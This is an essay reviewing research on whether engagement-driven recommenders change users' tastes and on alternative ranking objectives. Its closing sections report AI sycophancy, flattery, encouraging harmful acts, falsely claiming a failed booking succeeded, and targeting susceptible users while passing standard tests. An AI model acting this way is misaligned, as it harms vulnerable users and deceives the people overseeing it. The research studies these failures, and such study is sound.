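The best-known claim that a recommender changed users' tastes concerns YouTube. In 2018 the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that its recommendations became more and more extreme, with videos about jogging leading to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies leading to white supremacist rants. She wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

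An influential early audit by Ribeiro and colleagues seemed to support her. As *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, the audit covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million commenters. The researchers sorted the political channels by how extreme they were, with the white nationalist "alt-right" as the most extreme. People who commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later. YouTube also often recommended alt-right channels to people watching the milder ones, though the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right.

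Comments are useful because they leave a public record over several years, but they don't show why someone moved to a different channel. A viewer may have followed a recommendation, heard about the channel from a friend, or become more extreme for unrelated reasons and then looked for like-minded people. Most people who watch a video never comment on it. The recommendations in the audit weren't personalized, so they may have differed from the ones those commenters saw.

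Studies that track people's browsing suggest that viewers' own preferences influence what they watch more than recommendations do. A 2021 study led by Homa Hosseinmardi tracked web use in a large representative sample and found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites. People who watched radical videos on YouTube also tended to seek out similar material elsewhere. On average, their viewing of such videos didn't increase over the months of the study or within a session. In 2023, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined a national survey with browsing records and found that few people watched extremist channels. Those who did tended to be subscribers and to score high on hostile sexism.

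These findings make it unlikely that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. They are weaker evidence about how the committed viewers became committed. Someone who scores high on hostile sexism today may have held those attitudes before using YouTube, or may have picked them up there years ago. Browsing records also show what people clicked on but not what else YouTube offered them.

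### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender from the viewer. They took the viewing histories of 125 real cases from a panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. (Such viewers are rare. Only 144 of the 12,969 histories with any news in them fell into that group, and they came from 90 people.)

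For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always chose the top recommendation in the list beside the video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The three rule-following accounts watched less partisan material than the account copying the real person, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. The gap didn't grow or shrink as the accounts watched more, which counts against the idea that recommendations lead steadily toward extremes. Real viewers who had just watched several far-right videos in a row tended to keep watching them, while the recommendations led the rule-following accounts back toward the center.

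In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user would watch. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. They also became much rarer on the homepage, but a few remained after 90 videos, and they lingered there longer for accounts with longer far-right histories. YouTube's software seems to follow recent viewing. If it had learned to raise engagement by keeping people partisan, we might expect it to keep recommending partisan videos for longer.

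Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, makes their viewing more moderate. The comparison supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the real viewers were using the recommender too. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a list are far-right. An account that picks at random watches a far-right video 10% of the time, while a committed viewer picks one every time. The random account's viewing is much more moderate, even though every far-right video the viewer watched came from YouTube's recommendations. If the list had included no far-right videos, the viewer might have watched fewer.

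The accounts also had no tastes that could change. The experiment took each person's preferences from late 2021 and 2022 as given, so it can't show whether years of earlier recommendations had shaped them. YouTube overhauled its algorithm in 2019 and said this cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun the old version. The researchers had only desktop data and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

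Other audits with automated accounts have been less favorable to YouTube. One by Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts and found that YouTube directed those with right-wing histories to ideologically extreme videos. But as the accounts followed more recommendations, the videos became only slightly more extreme.

### Changing the recommendations people get

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on people. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies on a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the studies, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four. Some people got balanced lists, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted lists, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched.

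This design can separate changes in people's preferences from changes in what they were shown, because we can calculate how the slanted lists would affect someone who chose at random. The share of videos that person watched from their starting side would rise by about 12 percentage points. The slanted lists had about that effect on conservatives and half as much on liberals. People favored their own side by 4 or 5 points more than chance, but they did so with both kinds of list. So there is no sign that the slanted lists made people increasingly prefer one side.

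Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned politically moderate participants to start with a liberal or a conservative video. The first video had a large effect on what they chose afterward when the lists were slanted, because it determined what the lists contained, but it had no detectable effect when the lists were balanced. The balanced lists test whether the first video changes what people choose when everyone has the same options, although they measure the influence of only one video.

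The slanted lists hardly changed opinions either. In one of the three studies, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. The other effects on policy opinions were too small to distinguish from zero, in studies that could reliably detect a change of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth study, people watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the escalation made no difference. The series did move moderates somewhat toward whichever side it favored, so the survey could detect persuasion.

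People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is much longer than in most experiments on persuasion but very little compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people. Tastes could also change while opinions stay the same, since someone could develop a strong taste for angry videos about the minimum wage without changing their mind about what it should be.

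Slanted lists didn't reliably keep people on the site longer, either. In one study, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed about 7 minutes longer when given slanted lists, but in another, moderates who had started with a conservative video stayed about 5 minutes less. A system that maximized viewing time would have to learn which people to show them to.

### Have users become more predictable?

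Russell specifically claims that algorithms make people more predictable, and there is almost no evidence on this point. No published study appears to have followed users under two different recommenders and measured whether one group became easier to predict.

A few studies come near the question. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says that "only a tiny amount of work" exists on the predictability of recommender systems. It mentions a study of customers' purchases in which people were less predictable in the short run and more predictable in the long run. This isn't clear support for Russell, because the study was about how regularly people visited merchants. Someone may visit the same supermarket most weeks but on unpredictable days, without an algorithm having caused that pattern.

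*Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems using Structural Complexity Metrics* (Abeliuk, Campos and Valderrama, 2024) proposes a way to measure how predictable a set of user data is. The method alters some of the records of who chose what, then checks how much the overall pattern changes. A simple, stable pattern is easier to predict. A company could calculate this every year, but rising predictability might only mean that its feed had begun to offer everyone less variety.

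The research closest to Russell's claim concerns Amazon. *Trends in the Coerciveness of Amazon Book Recommendations* starts from the hypothesis that, as Amazon improved its recommender, users should have found it harder to change their preferences, which would make them "more predictable and profitable". *Empirical Insights into Preference Manipulation*, from the same project, points out that most earlier work used data from MovieLens, a university-run film site with much less commercial reason to manipulate anyone. Studying a real business is an improvement, but a customer could struggle to stop Amazon recommending thrillers long after going off them. In that case, the software would be failing to respond to a change in taste that had already happened.

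Changes in users' predictability are difficult to measure because other things also affect how accurate predictions are. Suppose 60% of a platform's predictions about whether users will click are correct in January, and 70% are correct in December. The users may have become more predictable, but the platform also has eleven more months of data on them, engineers may have improved its software, and the least predictable users may have left.

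A platform could avoid these problems by randomly assigning new users to an engagement-ranked or a chronological feed for a year. It would then show both groups the same randomly chosen posts and train identical software, on equal amounts of data from each group, to predict how users respond. If the software was right 70% of the time for the first group and 68% for the second, ranking would have made people about two percentage points more predictable, provided that similar numbers had quit each feed. The platform would also need to check that the first group clicked more, because users who ignore every post are predictable too but don't increase engagement.

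A large company could easily do this. At the time of the podcast experiment, Spotify already kept some users in "long-term hold out" groups, which it excluded from all home-screen experiments. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a more modest, long-running field experiment on films. It would vary which films people saw and which ones a site recommended, to find out how recommendations influence what people choose.

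### What the missing evidence means

Nobody seems to have measured whether feeds make people more predictable, so the lack of evidence doesn't count against Russell's claim that they do. It would still be a mistake to cite the claim as an established effect of social media.

Careful studies of short-term changes in opinion have found small effects or none. This is evidence against the idea that a feed transforms people in an afternoon. Whether it also applies to years of use depends on how quickly each small effect fades. Suppose a daily YouTube session moves someone's opinion by 0.001 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used, which is far too little for their experiments to detect. If a fraction *r* of the accumulated change survives from one day to the next, the total eventually settles at 0.001/(1 − *r*), unless nothing fades.

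| Share of the change that survives each day | Total after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.10 |
| All | 0.37 |

The same undetectable effect could therefore amount to nothing or to more than a third of the whole scale. In the Spotify experiment, the effects faded within weeks, which suggests that habits formed after one or two nudges don't last. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed began following new accounts, which would keep influencing what they saw even if their tastes stayed the same. We can't tell from either result how fast a change in taste fades after years of daily use.

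The research also doesn't show that recommenders have no effect, because no study has produced a precise estimate close to zero for the tastes of people who had used a feed for years. An average could also hide changes in a small group. *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, by Paul, quotes researchers from one study of extremist videos, who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's.

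## What happens when a platform optimizes for something other than engagement?

If maximizing engagement causes harm, a feed with a different objective should cause less harm. Companies have tried several alternatives, usually by adding terms to the weighted sum that ranks posts while keeping predicted clicks and watch time in that sum. They have mostly judged the results by retention (whether people keep coming back), so there is better evidence about the effects on companies than about the effects on users.

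### Quality ratings and surveys

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize what staff from seven platforms have learned about these alternatives. (Milli and colleagues' claim that surveys can improve retention comes from the same workshop.)

A quality rating is a score for a post that is the same for every viewer. Paid raters or software may produce it. One of Facebook's ratings, for example, reflects how much traffic a website attracts on its own. Many of the participants had found that higher-quality posts tend to have lower predicted engagement, especially in politics and health. Even so, most platforms give quality substantial weight, partly to satisfy advertisers and regulators, and partly because their staff believe it improves long-term retention.

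Platforms survey a sample of users about particular posts, for instance asking whether a post was worth their time. Software then predicts how everyone else would answer, and the platform adds the prediction as another term in the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys. The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predicted ratings would actually rate about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

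Even weak predictions can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook used people's dismissals of posts to predict what others would dislike, which reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

Changing how people feel is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. But that change mostly replaced one kind of engagement with another, so it was a weak test of what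 happens when a platform stops optimizing for engagement.

### Less engagement now, more later

If higher quality takes months to improve retention, a short test will make it look like a pure loss. A few long experiments suggest that this happens.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
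| Facebook removed some quality ratings from the ranking, including one for clickbait | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after one year |

The first two results became public through a YouTube executive's remarks in a book, leaked Facebook documents and a journalist's book, so outsiders can't check the methods. The results are still informative because they agree, even though YouTube was adding a quality signal and Facebook was removing some quality signals.

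*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, says such reversals are unusual. The participants thought that published research exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals make more interesting stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, researchers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months, though two months would have been too short to catch Facebook's two-year reversal. But the participants named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions.

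More often, a short test shows the direction of an effect correctly but underestimates its size. Sigerson and colleagues report that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If a constant fraction of the remaining effect arrives each day, a one-week test captures about 15% of the total and a two-week test about 28%. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

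A company therefore can't assume that it will later make up for a loss of engagement, though it has some reason to expect this when the loss comes from removing clickbait.

Companies can also rank directly for signs that people will return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, of a ranking that favored images people were likely to revisit. The number of active users rose by about 0.1%. Ranking this way takes into account more than the next click, but it still relies on behavior as evidence of what people want.

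### Favoring posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking favors posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes its aim as increasing understanding and trust across divides, without making everyone believe the same things. The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least.

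Suppose a platform has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users and three posts to rank.

| Post | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing senator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Explanation of a tax bill | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |
| Cat video | 60% | 70% | 65% | 60% |

A feed personalized for left-wing users would put the attack first. Ranking by average approval would put it second, ahead of the explanation. Bridging would put it last, because only one side likes it.

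Bridging, which rewards posts that win approval from both sides of a divide, may encourage shallow posts such as cat videos. Ovadya and Thorburn list this as an open problem. Creators might also learn to make "bridging-bait" that wins approval from both sides without improving relations between them. Someone also has to choose which divisions matter, because a post that appeals to both librarians and people who like fishing probably doesn't reduce any conflict.

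The best-known working example of bridging is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Roughly speaking, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. But this system only selects notes, and most of the evidence on using bridging to rank whole feeds comes from outside the platforms.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative feeds. The one closest to this definition favored political posts likely to appeal to both parties. It had no significant effect on polarization by itself. It significantly reduced time spent on X, while the other four feeds appeared to increase it.

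*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes a shorter experiment that tested 1,000 Americans before and after they read three posts on each of six topics. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another ranking favored posts expected to make the group's judgments more accurate, and it did improve accuracy. Both results are encouraging, but reading three posts on a topic is very different from using a daily feed.

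### Letting users set the values

A platform could let each user choose an objective instead of choosing a better one for everyone. In experiments described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scored posts from each person's X feed from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values. Users then set a slider between −1 and 1 for each value. If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

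Most of the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders chose settings that resembled the values they had reported in a questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39. X's own ranking had featured pleasure and novelty most strongly. The new feeds featured nearly all the values more strongly, but the increase was more than three times as large for values such as caring and equality as for values such as achievement and wealth.

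The researchers tested whether people could recognize the feed they had designed when it appeared beside X's own. They didn't ask which feed people preferred. In the main experiment with sliders, 250 people picked the right feed 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Those who had changed only one slider were right 73% of the time. So the sliders had a noticeable effect, but a fairly subtle one when people combined several values. Each person used the system in a single session, so the results don't show whether anyone would keep using such a feed.

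Many people might never use the sliders. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users adjust ranking controls other than following accounts. Meta found that only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The platform's default objective would then still determine most people's feeds.

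### A recommender that keeps asking

Russell's proposed machine would treat clicks as evidence of what a person wants, but stay unsure what that is. When an answer was worth the interruption, it would ask the person.

Suppose someone has watched several diet videos to the end. The software estimates a 60% chance that they want more and a 40% chance that they would rather not see them but can't look away. Let another diet video be worth 1 to a person who wants it and −2 to one who doesn't, and let a neutral video be worth 0. Showing the diet video is then worth

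0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2.

If asking annoys the user by 0.1, and the user answers truthfully, the software can show the video only if it is welcome. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Asking is the best choice when the chance that the person wants the video is between 10% and 95%. A system that maximizes watch time gains nothing by asking, because the person will probably watch either way.

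The closest example in use of a platform optimizing for something other than engagement may be a system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen users "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). It uses the answers to improve its recommendations, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) claims gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports similar gains from a seven-day test on another short-video platform.

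Meta surveys users at random, which gives it a fairer sample than relying on those who volunteer opinions, but the machine Russell proposes would ask when it was unsure and the answer could change its choice. Meta also asks only how well a video matches users' interests. Someone with an eating disorder might truthfully answer that a diet video matches theirs very well, even if watching it harms them.

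Few people answer surveys, which is a problem for any platform that relies on them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research news service that kept its weekly surveys short and still got very low participation. Asking more often would give the software better data, but each question takes up the user's time and patience. A platform can instead predict the missing answers, but this brings back the problem of weak predictions.

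Survey scores can also become targets. Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's figures, the match between recommendations and users' "true interests" rose from 48.3% to more than 70% after Meta began using the surveys. If Meta judges true interests by the survey answers, part of that rise only reflects software getting better at predicting the answers it was trained to predict.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that people rarely give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose questions that suit its existing goals. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) compares survey measures by how well they predict whether users return. A company that selects questions on that basis is using stated preferences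 to pursue retention, and it will drop questions that reveal regret but don't predict whether users leave.

Optimizing for users' sincere ratings can still favor a misleading feed. In the Copenhagen experiment, personalized engagement ranking left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs of any ranking tested, yet they rated its posts as more insightful. A platform that maximized perceived insight would have chosen that ranking.

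### Do better objectives cost money?

The commercial objection to giving up engagement is that a company would lose users and advertising revenue. Cunningham (2023) says in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would sacrifice a lot of engagement to get it. If so, a company can afford a better objective if people keep coming back.

People do seem to use a platform noticeably less when it abandons engagement as an objective altogether. In the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A group of users that Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. But these losses are weak evidence of how much usage would fall under other objectives, because a chronological feed isn't designed to find posts that people would value.

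Partial changes have had mixed results. Stalinski's experiment suggests that a platform loses business when it removes toxic posts, at least if its competitors keep theirs. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds slightly reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X, and they conclude that the economics don't rule out healthier algorithms. That seems right for changes of this size, although time spent is only a rough guide to revenue.

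The successes at Meta, Pinterest and the short-video platform call for more caution, because companies decide which tests to publish. For every published survey model that raised retention, there may be several unpublished ones that lowered it. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helps retention.

A profit-seeking company has much less reason to adopt a change that helps people spend fewer evenings on the app than one that improves retention. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing content's pull on users' impulsive selves makes visits more valuable to users but shorter. A platform that earns money from each item viewed would therefore lose revenue unless enough people came back more often.

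## Is the fixed objective to blame, or the users and the companies?

A platform that changes its objective will do less harm only if the objective was causing the harm. The cause may instead be viewers who want divisive content, or networks of followers who spread it without help from an algorithm. The companies may also want engagement, in which case the software has the objective they intended. Or the harm may come from the platform's design and users' behavior together.

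### Do people already want it?

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, argue that far-right videos meet an existing demand. Unemployment, isolation and distrust of institutions draw some people, especially men, to far-right politics, and older media offered them little that matched their views. YouTube made it easy to supply videos that did, since one person can record an hour of video in an hour and live on viewers' donations. On this account, the recommender mostly introduces people to channels they were already inclined to like.

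An early draft made a stronger claim. Horta Ribeiro (2019), who led the audit of YouTube comments, quotes it as saying that "the audience already existed", so the videos hadn't radicalized moderates. The published version says only that it is premature to discuss radicalization without considering that the audience may already have existed. It also accepts that what drew people to the videos is hard to separate from how the videos affected them.

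Their main evidence is that viewing of far-right channels began to fall in mid-2017, well before YouTube started demoting such videos in January 2019, so the demotion can't have started the decline. Most of the later growth in political viewing on the right came from mainstream conservatives joining YouTube, and some far-right viewers may have moved to their channels. But YouTube constantly adjusts its recommender, and it had also been cutting advertising income from political videos. The timing therefore doesn't show that recommendations had no role in the fall, and it is even weaker evidence about their role in the earlier rise.

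In *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger proposed testing whether viewers' comments on a channel's earlier videos predict the content of its later videos. If they do, creators are probably following their audience, and YouTube could discourage extreme videos by refusing to pay for them. If they don't, the creators are more likely to be ideologues, and YouTube would have to demote or ban them. Even if the comments are predictive, the algorithm might still be partly responsible, because recommendations affect which viewers comment.

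"Demand" can mean what people click on or what they want. In the audit of Twitter, readers wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the ones they would otherwise have seen, so it wasn't just giving them what they wanted. A similar test on YouTube could rank videos by what viewers say they want more of. Demand would be a good explanation for the success of far-right videos if they kept their audience under this ranking, but the objective would be a better one if they lost most of it.

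### A platform of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that the problem lies in how networks grow. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona drawn from a large survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

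The users sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within a group. The most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was close to zero in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg think reposting explains these patterns. People repost what provokes them, and their followers discover new accounts through those reposts. Provocative accounts therefore gain followers, who spread their posts further. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm.

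However, their basic platform did rank posts by engagement in a simple way. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five chosen from popular posts by other people. Of the six changes they tested, only chronological order fully removed that ranking.

| Change to the platform | Inequality of attention | Following within own party | Influence of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
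| Chronological order | Much lower | No reduction | Higher |
| Fewer heavily reposted posts | Lower | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
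| Hidden biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Engagement ranking was responsible for much of the inequality in this simulation. Without it, the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. But ranking doesn't explain why users followed their own side, and partisan users became more influential when it was gone. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed. (They measured how partisan the influential users were, not how hostile their posts were.)

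The biggest doubt is whether the simulated users behave like people. A language model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, because it has learned a stereotype. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns, but they may have learned the same stereotype.

Another simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), found that ranking had a large effect on what users engage with. Its researchers, at least one of them from Meta, showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users. Moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or celebrity cues did. The effects of adding news were similar to those in a study of real people, but the researchers didn't make that comparison for moving news up the feed. The two simulations are compatible,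 since ranking could determine which posts get attention while users still mostly follow their own side.

Experiments on real platforms have mostly changed people's feeds long after they chose whom to follow. To test the network explanation, a platform could give some new communities a ranked feed and others a chronological one from the first day. If the networks became as partisan and unequal with the chronological feed as with the ranked one, ranking would not be the main cause.

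### What if the objective suits the company?

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes a developer, Mark, who builds a recommender to maximize engagement. In one version of the story, he learns that it has sharply increased polarization, but he changes nothing. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, because the software does what its operator wants but harms others. In the other version, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. That is a failure of direct alignment, because the software has not met even its operator's goals.

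Critics of the companies blame business decisions rather than the fixed objective. Edelson writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable. Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that users considered "bad for the world" because the stronger version made people open the app less often. If a company knows about a harm and could reduce it but prefers the revenue, its engineers haven't misspecified the objective. In that case, a machine that was better at learning what its operator wanted would make the problem worse.

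The best reason to blame the fixed objective is that engagement is often a poor proxy for what the company itself wants. Facebook sent fewer notifications, and YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Both changes reduced use at first but raised it later. Maximizing short-term engagement would have been a mistake in both cases, even for a company that cared only about profit.

Both explanations can be true of the same feed. Here is an example with invented scores for three feeds a company could choose.

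| Feed | Engagement this month | Company's profit over ten years | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 95 | 120 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 100 |

Software that maximizes this month's engagement makes different choices from those a company would make if it could foresee its profits. A better proxy for profit would fix that. But the company's most profitable choices would still differ from the ones that are best for society, and closing that gap would take regulation, pressure from users or advertisers, or a company willing to give up some profit.

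A company's response to discovering a harm can help distinguish the two explanations. Facebook eventually stopped rewarding "angry" reactions, apparently without reducing activity, which suggests the old weight was a mistake. Its decision about "bad for the world" posts looks more like a conflict of interest. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms, thinks profit is only part of the reason platforms haven't done more. Bad publicity has damaged them, and some of their staff have tried to improve the feeds, but the experiments platforms rely on can't detect many of the harms.

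Defenders of Russell's argument could go further and say that profit is also an incomplete proxy, since it leaves out most of what people value. The company would then be pursuing a fixed objective too, and its conflict with society would be another example of the same problem. But a factory that pollutes a river would also be an example, so broadening the argument this way makes social media weaker evidence about machines in particular.

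### When design and behavior combine

Narayanan thinks many effects of social media emerge from users and algorithms together, much as adding a road can slow traffic across a whole network because drivers change their routes. He therefore objects to choosing between the claims that people on Twitter are too negative and that the algorithm rewards negativity.

Such effects can be hard to predict. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, making users 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold, because people who don't see a post can't pass it on. Facebook's attempts to correct its 2018 formula may have gone wrong for a similar reason. After the company cut the weight on reshares, comments counted for far more than any other reaction. Narayanan suspects that this rewarded posts designed to start arguments.

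If he is right, there may be no good answer to how much of the harm is the algorithm's fault. Suppose 40% of the posts people see are hostile when quarrelsome users have an engagement-ranked feed. The figure would be 10% if the feed were chronological, and 5% if the feed stayed the same but the users were calmer. Changing the feed would remove three-quarters of the hostile posts, and changing the users would remove seven-eighths. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the hostility requires both causes. The company still has good reason to change the feed, since it can't change its users' characters.

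Researchers could test for this kind of interaction by making the same ranking change in communities with different habits. If the effect were about the same everywhere, they could judge the objective largely on its own. If it varied widely, a finding from X might not apply to Nextdoor.

Narayanan's view is more compatible with Russell's than it first appears. He calls many of social media's familiar problems relatively direct consequences of optimizing for engagement, and he wants platforms to keep recommendation algorithms but give them other goals. The argument about fixed objectives also predicts unintended harm, but such harm is only weak evidence for it, because complex systems produce surprises whether or not a machine is maximizing anything.

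### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Chatbots are a useful comparison because they can be trained on users' approval but have no followers, reposts or professional creators. If they develop similar problems, a bad proxy can do harm without those features of social media.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting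 sycophancy.

The update did well in A/B tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive response from users and launched the update. The rollout finished on April 25, and the company began a full rollback three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

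This resembles the story of the second Mark. OpenAI optimized an update partly for a measure of approval, disliked the result and reversed the update, even though users in its tests had liked the new model. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the model harmed.

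### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small language model that its developer had trained to behave safely. The model talked to the users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

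In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

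The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when users were not explicitly described as gullible. Such behavior is easy to miss. A company that read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the original.

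The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

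A setting about advice comes closest to Russell's mechanism. Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they did it, they enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. It thus influenced users' actions to earn higher ratings afterward, much as a long-horizon recommender might influence users to earn later clicks. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. When they tried training models over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and the behavior got no worse than with one or two steps.

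These experiments have an advantage over most studies of feeds, because the researchers could watch a well-behaved model change as they trained it on a new objective. Their main limitation is that language models played the users and supplied the ratings, so we can't tell how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. But the result for the 2% suggests the number wouldn't have to be large.

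### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. It looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed subjects such as relationships.

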